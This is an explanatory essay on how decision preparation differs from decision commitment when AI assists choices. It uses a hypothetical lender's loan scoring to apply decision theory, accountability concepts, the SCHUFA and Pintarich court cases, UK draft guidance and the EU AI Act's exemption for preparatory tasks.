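# Decision Preparation and Decision Commitment in AI-Assisted Decision-Making

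## What it means to prepare a decision and to commit to one

AI-assisted decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence to help people make choices, such as whom to hire, which patient to treat first, or which loan to grant. It has two parts. Decision preparation informs a choice without settling it, and includes gathering facts, forecasting, and listing or ranking options. Decision commitment is the act that settles the choice, puts it into effect, and makes somebody answerable for it. People disagree about where preparation ends and commitment begins, and about whether a machine may do both.

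A well-known rule comes from a page of IBM training material that apparently dates from 1979. The page begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and continues "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author gave the date and the IBM origin. Somebody had found the page among their father's work documents, but a flood later destroyed it, and an IBM archivist searched for the presentation without success. IBM now prints the sentence on its website, credited to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", above Doug Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*. No surrounding pages survive to show what the writer meant by a "management decision".

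The word "therefore" connects a claim about accountability, that nobody can call a computer to account, to a claim about authority, or who may decide. That step needs a premise that the page leaves out, namely that only someone whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision. *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, a blog post by Esoterikos Daimonas, accepts that computers cannot answer for what they do but rejects this premise, concluding "therefore all computer decisions are management decisions". A firm that follows IBM's version needs a manager to make each decision, while one that follows the blog's version can let the computer decide, provided that its managers answer for the results.

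### A lender with 1,000 applications

In a hypothetical case, a lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans. An AI system reads each file, estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, turns the estimate into a score, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer opens the file, sees the score and the recommendation, and clicks to approve or refuse. If the officer approves, the lender sends an offer, the applicant signs it, and the lender pays out the money. A credit director, who reports to the lender's board, chose the cut-off score that separates the two recommendations.

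AI loan scoring can lead a lender to reject applicants who would have repaid, and such an applicant may lose a flat or a business. The error never appears in the lender's books, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In Bonderud's article, the consultant Guy Pearce treats AI loan scoring as fairly low stakes, since at worst some borrowers default and the company has to pursue them in court. That worst case covers only the loans the lender makes and omits the applicants it wrongly rejects.

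### What counts as a decision

Herbert Simon, whose work set the main line of research on decisions in organisations, divided decision-making in 1960 into intelligence, design and choice. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) explain in *Opening up Decision Making* that intelligence reduces the confusing messages of the environment to a diagnosis of the problem, design develops alternative solutions, and analysis then narrows these to the choice of one. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, add a fourth phase, review.

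Most of what the AI system does for the lender is intelligence, with a little design if it can propose a smaller loan or a longer term. Psychologists also call some of this work "predecisional processes". The symposium proceedings *Predecisional Processes in Decision Making* use the term for searching for, acquiring and evaluating information before choosing a course of action. This is close to decision preparation as defined above, but it leaves out inventing options.

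Simon's phases classify the mental work well enough, but they do little to explain what makes a choice binding. The AI system compares approval with refusal and selects one, and the officer clicks a minute later. Both acts could count as choices in Simon's sense, so something else must explain why only the officer's selection moves money.

Ronald Howard was a founder of decision analysis, which applies probability and the theory of preferences to practical decisions. In a 1968 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), he described following a course of action as an "irreversible allocation of resources, an act that we call making a decision". Most later writers quote the definition with "irrevocable" in place of "irreversible". In *What is a decision?* (2026), the retired operations researcher Warren Powell traces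 that wording to a 1966 paper and notes that Howard's 2015 book added the requirement of a choice between two or more alternatives.

Neither adjective is literally accurate, since a lender can buy back a loan, forgive it or sue over it. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* likens a decision to writing a cheque and delivering it to the payee, but acknowledges that a new decision may reverse it. The definition should therefore depend on how hard the decision is to reverse, which is a matter of degree. The "commitment point" is the step in a process after which nobody can change the outcome easily or through ordinary procedures.

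Powell instead objects that Howard's definition excludes planning. A navigation app works out a route that may change with the traffic, and a planning model may find the best actions for a company that never carries them out. Powell wants to count both as decisions, which is sensible for someone who builds such software, because the software does select among alternatives. But the exclusion is useful to someone who has to say who decided, because it treats the route on the screen as preparation and the driver's taking the exit as commitment.

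Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) reached a similar definition by studying 25 decision processes in organisations. *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* defines a decision as "a specific commitment to action (usually a commitment of resources)" (quoted on the blog Value Investing World, 2007). The process leading to it starts when someone identifies a stimulus for action and ends with the commitment. Howard's definition requires a commitment of resources, whereas this one treats it as usual but not necessary, so a commitment to act can come before any money moves. The model also separates authorisation from choice, so the person who picks an option need not be the person who approves it.

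Applied to the lender, the definitions put the decision at different moments.

| Definition | Approved loan | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Simon: choice among alternatives | The officer settles on approval, or the system recommends it | The officer settles on refusal, or the system recommends it |
| Howard: allocation that is hard to reverse | The lender signs the agreement or pays out | Hard to say, since no money moves |
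| Mintzberg: specific commitment to action | The officer's click sets the offer in motion | The officer's click sets the refusal letter in motion |

Refusals are hard to fit into Howard's definition because the lender keeps its money and could reverse its decision the next day at almost no cost. Howard's remark that time is perhaps the resource whose allocation is least reversible suggests an answer. By the time the lender reconsiders, the seller of the flat may have found another buyer, which the applicant cannot undo. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to say whose resources count.

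By 1995, Mintzberg was much less sure than in the 1976 study that decisions happen at an identifiable moment. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues still define a decision as a commitment to action, but they argue that it is often a construct that observers impose afterwards. For example, when a company announces that it will build a factory, a researcher may find the board minute that records the decision, but the real commitment may have come six months earlier, when the owner visited the site and made up her mind. They also quote a General Motors executive who often did not know when the company had made a decision, because somebody would sum up a developing position and the others would nod.

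They make a partial exception for bureaucracies, whose rules require a formal commitment before anyone acts. A lender is such an organisation, and it records every click. But a click, like the board minute, can record a decision that was already made. If officers follow the recommendation nearly every time, the credit director may have settled most of the 1,000 cases when the cut-off was entered into the software.

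### Allocation, intention and answerability

"Commitment" has so far meant an allocation that is hard to undo. The word has at least two other meanings, and people arguing about whether a machine can commit often switch from one meaning to another.

A person can be committed to a course of action before spending anything on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of this settled kind of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends to do something, rather than merely wanting to, treats the question as closed unless there is reason to reopen it. They then work out how to do it and rule out options that would conflict with it. Suppose the lender's credit committee resolves to lend less to restaurants next year. No money has moved and the committee could easily change its mind, but officers stop inviting applications from restaurants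 and the marketing team drops its campaign.

According to the entry *Decision quality* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Howard and Ali Abbas hold that a mental commitment or intention is not a decision, and their example is a person who claims to have decided to diet. They are right about dieters, but in an organisation other people arrange their work around an intention once they know of it, which makes it hard to abandon. An intention can become an allocation of resources without a clear moment of change, which is part of what troubled Langley and colleagues.

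In the remaining sense of commitment, a person who signs, promises or puts their name to something binds themselves to answer to others for it. A director who signs off a lending policy takes on this obligation even if somebody else wrote every line. A person can make this kind of commitment without making the others, since the director may have no firm view of the policy and signing may use no resources. It does require another party to whom the person is answerable.

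Human decisions usually combine these kinds of commitment. The loan officer makes up their mind, releases the money and expects questions if the loan goes bad. With software, they can occur separately. A program that transfers £10,000 to a borrower has made an allocation that is hard to undo, and it would be odd to deny that it committed anything in Howard's sense. Whether software can form intentions is an open question, since Bratman described intention largely by its role in planning, and in the 1980s he worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack on a design for artificial agents that hold plans in this way. The claim that only people can commit is strongest when commitment means taking on a duty to answer for the decision, and much harder to defend when it means allocating money.

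### Accountability, authority and cause

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), narrows "accountability" from a loose term of praise to a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lender that publishes a glossy description of its scoring method has explained itself, but it is not accountable in this sense if no one can question it and judge its answer. The officer's forum is the credit director, the director's is the board, and the lender's may be a regulator or a court.

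*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines accountability more narrowly, as an obligation to give an account to a forum that can question and evaluate conduct. This definition omits possible consequences. The omission matters little for a human manager, because consequences tend to follow a bad evaluation anyway, but it may be decisive for a computer. Current AI systems can produce reasons on request and answer follow-up questions, so IBM's opening line is at least debatable under Hill's definition. Under Bovens's definition, the dispute is about what could count as a consequence for software.

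A contributor to Andy Masley's blog thinks this dispute is easy to resolve, because AI systems escape accountability only if the word means punishment that hurts. On this view, we hold people accountable to improve their behaviour or to stop them from continuing, and training already does that to AI systems. That is one purpose of accountability, but correcting a system doesn't make it answerable for what it did, any more than a recall makes a car's brakes answerable. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refused wants an explanation and access to someone who can put the decision right, and improving next year's model provides neither.

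Hill defines authority as permission to commit, and people can hold it without ever having to account for its use. A loan officer whose refusals nobody reviews has authority but, in practice, no forum to answer to. The credit director, however, answers to the board for hundreds of refusals that the director never saw.

Causing an outcome is also different from having authority over it or being accountable for it. Suppose a clerk at a credit bureau records a default against the wrong person, the AI system lowers that person's score, and the officer refuses the loan. The clerk's mistake caused the refusal, but the clerk had no authority over the loan and is accountable only for the bad record. The AI system also contributed to the refusal, but that doesn't establish whether it had permission to refuse the loan or whether anyone can hold it to account. In ordinary speech, "the computer turned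 me down" covers causation, permission and accountability together.

### The questions in dispute

For Hill, preparing a decision means forming a judgement, which many people and systems can share, and committing to it is the selection or authorisation that binds the organisation to action. On paper, the lender commits when the officer clicks, but the line could also be drawn at the cut-off score, the signed agreement or the payment. The law has its own definitions.

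People also disagree about whether a decider must have something to gain or lose in order to commit to a decision. Some hold that a machine with nothing at risk can only advise. Neither Howard's definition nor Mintzberg's requires such a stake, so anyone who thinks it essential has to argue for it separately.

People may not be able to stay accountable for what AI prepares. Pearce warns in Bonderud's article that shared accountability often leads to none. Hill, in a theoretical article without measurements, describes how problems can arise even when everyone is competent. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Along the way, the assumptions and doubts in the original drop out, and the executive commits the organisation without being able to see or challenge the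 grounds for doing so. The same can happen to the lender with a single applicant. The system may have so little data on a recent immigrant that its estimate is unreliable, while the officer's screen shows a score of 540 and the word "refuse". The officer can still sign the decision and must still explain it, but may have only the score to explain it with.

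## Finding the point at which a decision is made

Suppose a lender, to save time, has its software close every loan application that scores below a floor and send the applicant a refusal letter. Of 1,000 applications, 600 fall below the floor, and nobody at the lender reads them. A loan officer reads the other 400, approves 250 and refuses 150. The lender still tells applicants that its loan officers make the decisions. That is true of all 250 approvals, but the software made 600 of the 750 refusals, or 80%, based on the score alone.

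Job titles and signatures are a poor guide to who made a decision. Tracing the process from the first input to the effect on the applicant is more reliable.

### Tracing the steps

1. List every step, from the first input to the effect on the person concerned. Include steps that feel like administration, such as setting a threshold, sorting a queue or posting a letter.
2. For each step, write down which outcomes it rules out.
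3. Estimate what it would cost to undo the step, both for the organisation and for the person affected.
4. Name the people who could still change the outcome, and check how often they do.
5. Mark the step after which nobody will change it. This is the commitment point.

The last instruction uses "will" rather than "can" because someone can nearly always change the outcome. The credit director could reopen all 600 closed files tomorrow, but that doesn't help the applicants if the director never does it. The lender's records can show whether closed files are reopened in practice. If no file that scored below the floor has ever ended in a loan, the outcome was fixed by the time the score came out. If officers regularly review the closed files and approve 50 of them, the commitment point comes later.

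| Step | What it rules out | Cost of undoing it | Who could still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit director sets the floor | A loan for anyone who later scores below it | A changed setting, until applications arrive | The director or the board |
| Software scores the files | For 600 applicants, a reading by the officer | Almost nothing | Any officer could open a closed file, but none does |
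| Software sends 600 refusal letters | The loan, unless the applicant complains | Little for the lender, perhaps a lost flat for the applicant | The director, after a complaint |
| Officer reads 400 files and clicks | A loan for 150 applicants | As above | The officer or the director |
| Lender sends 250 offers | Very little, since applicants may decline | An awkward withdrawal | The lender or the applicant |
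| Applicant signs and lender pays | Keeping the money | Repayment or a court claim | Nobody, in the ordinary course |

A single process can have several commitment points. For the 600, the commitment point is the scoring, because no one reviews what happens afterwards. For the 150, it is the officer's click. For the 250, it depends on whether a fraud check ever stops a loan after the offer has gone out. If this sometimes happens, the lender commits when the applicant signs. If nothing ever stops a loan at that stage, the lender has in effect committed at the click.

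The credit director's role is harder to classify. The director chose a minimum score without knowing who would fall below it. Neither that minimum nor an applicant's score is enough on its own to refuse anyone. The director committed the lender to a policy, and the software applied it to refuse 600 applicants. Both steps belong on the list because they can go wrong separately. An applicant who thinks the minimum is too high would need to complain to the director, but whoever runs the scoring would have to deal with a file that contains someone else's default.

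Courts sometimes have to establish exactly when a decision was made. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes an earlier refugee case, *Semunigus*, in which a tribunal member signed a decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the registry. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments. Staff sealed the copies on 16 June, and the registry wrote to the applicant on 18 June. Justice Finn held that the new arguments had come too late. He said a decision requires a conclusion and then an act that stops the decision-maker from revisiting it "at his or her option", and that signing the paper and handing it over was such an act. The member could easily have retrieved the paper, so how hard a step is to undo does not alone determine whether a decision has been made. A legal rule can make a decision final even when it is physically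 easy to reverse. The judges who heard the appeal all accepted Finn's test but disagreed about how it applied to those facts.

Australian courts generally require a decision to be final or determinative, at least in practice, before they may review it under the main judicial review statute. An intermediate conclusion does not ordinarily count. The EU Court of Justice, however, has held that a credit score can be a decision in its own right, even though it looks like an intermediate conclusion.

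### SCHUFA: a score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests "solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects, and notes that most delivery of online advertising falls outside the article. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the 600 unread refusals clearly fall within the article. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the article works as a general prohibition, so nobody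 has to invoke it.

SCHUFA, a private German firm, calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary, *To Score Is to Decide*) and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do anything more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

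In a judgment of 7 December 2023, which Noguera reprints in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, the Court ruled that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The Court considered the effect significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases"; this reasoning would have failed if the bank had often lent to people with low scores.

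The Court also argued that treating the score as only a "preparatory act", with the bank alone making the decision, would leave a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it had bought the score without knowing how SCHUFA produced it. The Court refused to read the article in a way that allowed companies to create this gap by dividing the work between them.

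According to Noguera, companies had generally assumed that Article 22 did not apply to them if a person made the final decision, and in this case a bank employee did make the final refusal. After the ruling, firms that sell scores can no longer assume this. If the lender in the example bought its scores from a bureau, and its officer opened all 1,000 files but nearly always refused applicants with low scores, the bureau would still be making automated decisions.

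The ruling is limited in scope. The Court left open whether the bank had also made an automated decision. It tied its argument about the gap to cases with three parties, and the argument is much weaker where a lender calculates its own scores, since that lender can explain them. The Court also did not hold that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful. It told the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their production.

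Genicot welcomes the result but finds it awkward that whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it. One bank may refuse everyone below a threshold while another treats the same score as one factor among many, so SCHUFA has made a decision only in the first case, even though it did the same thing in both. SCHUFA must also give people certain information before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how a bank, landlord or employer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

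The objection is sound if the ruling is meant to identify who decided. SCHUFA did not choose the threshold at which the bank stopped lending, and a score of 85.96% cannot lead to a refusal until someone sets that threshold. But the ruling works well as a way to identify who must explain the score, because only SCHUFA can explain it.

Later cases have made the duty to explain more concrete. In February 2025, the Court held in case C-203/22 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo reports that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

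Regulators have also applied Article 22 to decisions that are easy to reverse. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for automatic decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed poor. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. Uber can restore an account with very little effort, but doing so does not give the driver back the income lost in the meantime. Considering only the effort Uber needs to reverse a deactivation would therefore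 place the commitment point too late.

### Pintarich: a letter that did not count

An Australian court reached an almost opposite result about a letter. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The software produced a letter, which went out on 8 December without the official having read it. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

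Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The tax office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded a further A$344,604.90. It later called the letter a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to make the 2016 decision, because its letter had already waived nearly all the interest.

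The Federal Court of Australia rejected his appeal in May 2018 by two judges to one. All three agreed that Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that there was no decision to waive the interest. Following Finn's definition, they reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay. Although the letter expressed a conclusion about the interest, he had not reached one, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than A$75,000.

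The statute gives this view some support, because it allowed the tax office to waive this interest only if the office was satisfied, for example, that special circumstances made a waiver fair. A power with that condition is supposed to involve somebody considering the circumstances, and it would be strange if someone could exercise it just by choosing the wrong template. The majority did not need to rely on this point. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often".

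Justice Kerr doubted this in his dissent. He wrote that Australian departments already relied routinely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. The official had authority over the request and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, a typist gets it wrong, and the official signs it unread. A court order binds people even when it doesn't express what the judge intended, and the court has procedures for correcting the mistake. If agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an official privately thought, nobody, including the bank that lent Pintarich the money, could safely rely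 on one.

Kerr's approach would not bind an agency to every software error. He pointed out that the tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, which earlier cases sometimes allow an agency to make again, but it chose not to. Whether a decision exists and whether it should stand are separate questions. The majority's test does not separate them, because a serious enough mistake means there was never a decision to correct. Pintarich might also have had a claim in contract, or for having relied on the tax office's promise, but his lawyers raised these claims only on appeal and all three judges refused to hear them.

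The software in this case only filled in a template. The official sent out the text it produced without reading it, a mistake that is much easier to make now that AI systems draft whole letters. Parliament can deal with part of the problem one statute at a time. For example, Kerr cited a 2011 law on registering business names, under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own.

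### Where each test fails

The two courts were answering different questions under different laws. The EU Court considered who owed OQ an explanation, and the Australian court considered whether an official had used a power. Each approach can still serve as a general test. Under a test of effect, the decision is whatever settled the outcome for the person concerned, while a test of mental process requires somebody to have reached a conclusion and expressed it.

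The test of mental process gives the wrong result for the lender's 600 unread files. Nobody reached a conclusion about any of those applicants, so under this test the lender never decided to refuse them, and each has a refusal letter but no decision to challenge. The credit director never weighed the dozens of facts about each person that go into the score, so it would be a weak defense of the test to say that the director did the thinking when setting the floor and the letters merely express it. That defense would be good if the floor were a minimum income.

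A Western Australian court avoided a similar result in 2015. Two organisers had each applied to the Shire of Broome for a permit to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court held that by granting one application the shire had refused the other, even if no official had considered refusing it, because the first permit ruled out the second. The Federal Court of Australia's majority in *Pintarich* distinguished this as an unusual case about rights of review, and accepted that their own definition might not suit every issue.

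The test of effect goes wrong when a fact is decisive only because somebody has made it so. Suppose a lender refuses everyone under 18, and a program calculates each applicant's age from their date of birth. The result settles the matter every time, and the lender draws on it as strongly as possible. Judged by effect alone, the program decides to refuse applicants under 18. But its supplier could explain the calculation perfectly without helping those applicants understand the refusal, because the real decision was the age limit.

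Effect is a better guide to the commitment point than the mental test, because looking for effect also finds refusals that nobody considered. The mental test is still worth applying once that point is found. If no one with authority thought about the applicant, the sensible conclusion is that the lender still made a decision, but without a person considering the case, which is a reason to examine the decision.

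### The UK regulator's draft definition

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which also leave "decision" undefined. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, proposed a meaning on 31 March in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights.

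Software can carry out analysis, so the definition requires no human mind and covers the 600 refusals. The draft also deals with the age limit, because it excludes cases in which a system only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. In its example, a business chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others, so the decision was made by a person. By contrast, a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property makes the decision itself.

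The software is probably deciding in the lender's case, because although the floor resembles the payment card rule, the underlying score resembles the lettings platform. An older kind of credit scoring is harder to classify. If the credit director drew up a points table by hand, with ten points for a steady job and five for owning a home, the software would both apply a rule that a person had set and evaluate personal information. The draft's examples do not settle which of these should determine the classification.

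The words "may influence" make the definition very broad. The ICO counts a video service's film recommendation as a decision. A bureau's score would count whether or not the lender relied on it heavily, which removes the oddity that Genicot found in the EU ruling. But a great deal of decision preparation would count too. This breadth is workable for the ICO because the UK rules apply only to decisions that are also significant and solely automated, and those conditions mostly determine which cases are covered. Anyone who used the definition without them would count far too many things as decisions.

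The draft is stricter about timing. It treats a decision as "solely automated" unless a person is involved before the organisation applies it to anyone, while the outcome can still change. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they leave some cases unchecked. The lender therefore cannot show that a person took part in the 600 refusals by pointing to the director's care in setting the floor or the officer's careful reading of the other 400 files.

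The definition was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and later scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), the draft will also inform a statutory code of practice. A UK lender must already comply with Articles 22A to 22D, although the regulator may still change the definition of "decision" used to apply them.

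## Choosing what the AI system may contribute

A lender that wants its loan officer to make the decisions has to choose what the AI system shows the officer. It could show only the applicant's documents, or a finished refusal letter that the officer can send with one click. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. In rough order of how much of the decision each one settles, from least to most, an AI system can contribute a search, a summary, a forecast, a list of options, a ranking, a recommendation or a drafted decision.

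In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the selection stage, they used a ten-level scale. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person. They were more willing to automate the two information stages heavily than the selection stage, where a mistake could have serious consequences.

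Search belongs to the first stage, and summaries and forecasts belong to analysis. Lists of options, rankings and recommendations correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 of selection, and a drafted letter that is sent when the officer clicks is level 5. But the scale measures what the machine does, which is an imperfect guide to how much it determines the decision. For example, a search that finds one old court judgment can affect the outcome of a loan application more than a recommendation that the officer has learned to ignore.

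### What each contribution adds and how it steers

A search can find two missed rent payments in three years of bank statements within seconds, which saves the officer reading time. But a search for missed payments doesn't show the 34 payments that arrived on time. The officer also cannot tell whether the search missed a document.

A summary spares officers from finding and reading the documents themselves, so each officer can handle far more files. Its wording also influences their decisions. "Irregular income" accurately describes both a nurse who picks up extra shifts and a builder who was out of work for five months, and an officer who reads only that phrase will treat them alike.

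A forecast adds information that none of the documents contain, because a model fitted to millions of past loans can pick up regularities that no officer would see in a career. But the model's builders have to choose what it predicts, and officers can easily overlook that choice. Suppose the model predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment within 12 months. Someone who misses one payment and later repays in full counts as a failure, but an officer who sees "risk: 14%" will probably read it as the chance of losing the money.

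A list of options is most useful when it includes something the loan officer hadn't thought of, such as a smaller loan or a guarantor. An incomplete list does the most harm when it looks complete. For example, an officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse" may go years without suggesting a guarantor.

A ranking helps people decide which cases to review first when they don't have time to review them all. It can also determine which cases get reviewed at all. If the officer works down a ranked list of 1,000 applications and has time for only 400, the bottom 600 fare no better than if the lender had set a minimum score that excluded them, even though nobody decided on that cutoff.

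When the AI system makes a recommendation, it also weighs the evidence. This helps if the system weighs evidence better than the officer does, and recommendations make officers more consistent with one another. But the officer sees an answer before forming their own view, so their job becomes looking for a reason to disagree.

When the AI system drafts the decision, it supplies the reasons as well as the answer. This saves the most time, since writing the letter often takes longer than deciding. But an officer who disagrees has to write a new letter instead of approving the draft with a click. Officers may also sign reasons that they don't hold. An officer who is worried about the applicant's job might approve a letter that gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, and the applicant could then pay off the debts and still be refused a loan.

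### The EU exemption for a "preparatory task"

European law draws a line across this order, and draws it early. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those for a list of sensitive purposes in its Annex III. Judging whether a person is creditworthy, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for essential public benefits are all on the list. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does only minor work. The maker can rely on any one of four grounds:

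- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these grounds. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, and its possible effect on that assessment must be very low. Indexing, searching, processing and linking files are the standard examples. Output that informs a person's assessment can still be preparatory if it is general. For example, a system might give an official who handles benefit claims the relevant legal provisions, information on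 jurisdiction and internal guidelines. But the Commission considers that a system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role and therefore does not qualify.

The Commission recognises that even handling documents can steer a decision. In its example of a narrow procedural task, a system scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The same system could lose the exemption for such tasks if it filtered or hid documents, ranked them based on an evaluation, or labelled them "useful" and "less useful".

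Applying this reasoning to benefit claims divides nearly every contribution in two. The examples below extend the Commission's approach, and only those about legal provisions and hidden documents are close to the Commission's own examples.

| Contribution | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding the legal provisions for a type of claim | Hiding documents that the system rates as less useful |
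| Summary | A digest of the official guidance | A digest of what counts against this claimant |
| Forecast | National unemployment next year | This claimant's chance of finding work |
| List of options | Every outcome the law allows | The outcomes that suit this claimant |
| Ranking | Claims in order of arrival | Claims in order of merit |
| Recommendation | None | "Refuse" |
| Drafted decision | A blank template | A letter with the outcome and reasons filled in |

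A maker cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output. How people use the system matters only as evidence of the task it performs, for example that the task is procedural or preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Splitting the work among several programs doesn't by itself secure an exemption either. Suppose an employer buys one program that turns CVs into tables, another that compares each table with the job description, and a third that writes a shortlist. The first program would look harmless on its own, but the European Commission would judge all three together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A procedural or preparatory component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not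 feed or structure output that materially influences an individual case.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Sorting people by age need not be profiling, but estimating whether they will repay a loan is, so the lender's scoring system cannot qualify, however modest its role. The people profiled need not be the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews. Software that assesses only companies' balance sheets falls outside the credit category from the start, because that category covers the creditworthiness of people.

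The maker decides whether its own system is exempt, but it must document its reasoning and enter an exempt system in an EU database, where buyers can look it up. Market authorities can overrule the maker, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. If a company markets a general-purpose AI system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A buyer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system, say by using a document sorter to score job applicants, may take on the maker's duties.

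A system that loses the exemption is still legal, but it becomes high-risk and must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Those requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the original date of 2 August 2026.

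The guidelines will never be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also still seem to be a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a compliance firm's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, did not list adoption among the latest official developments.

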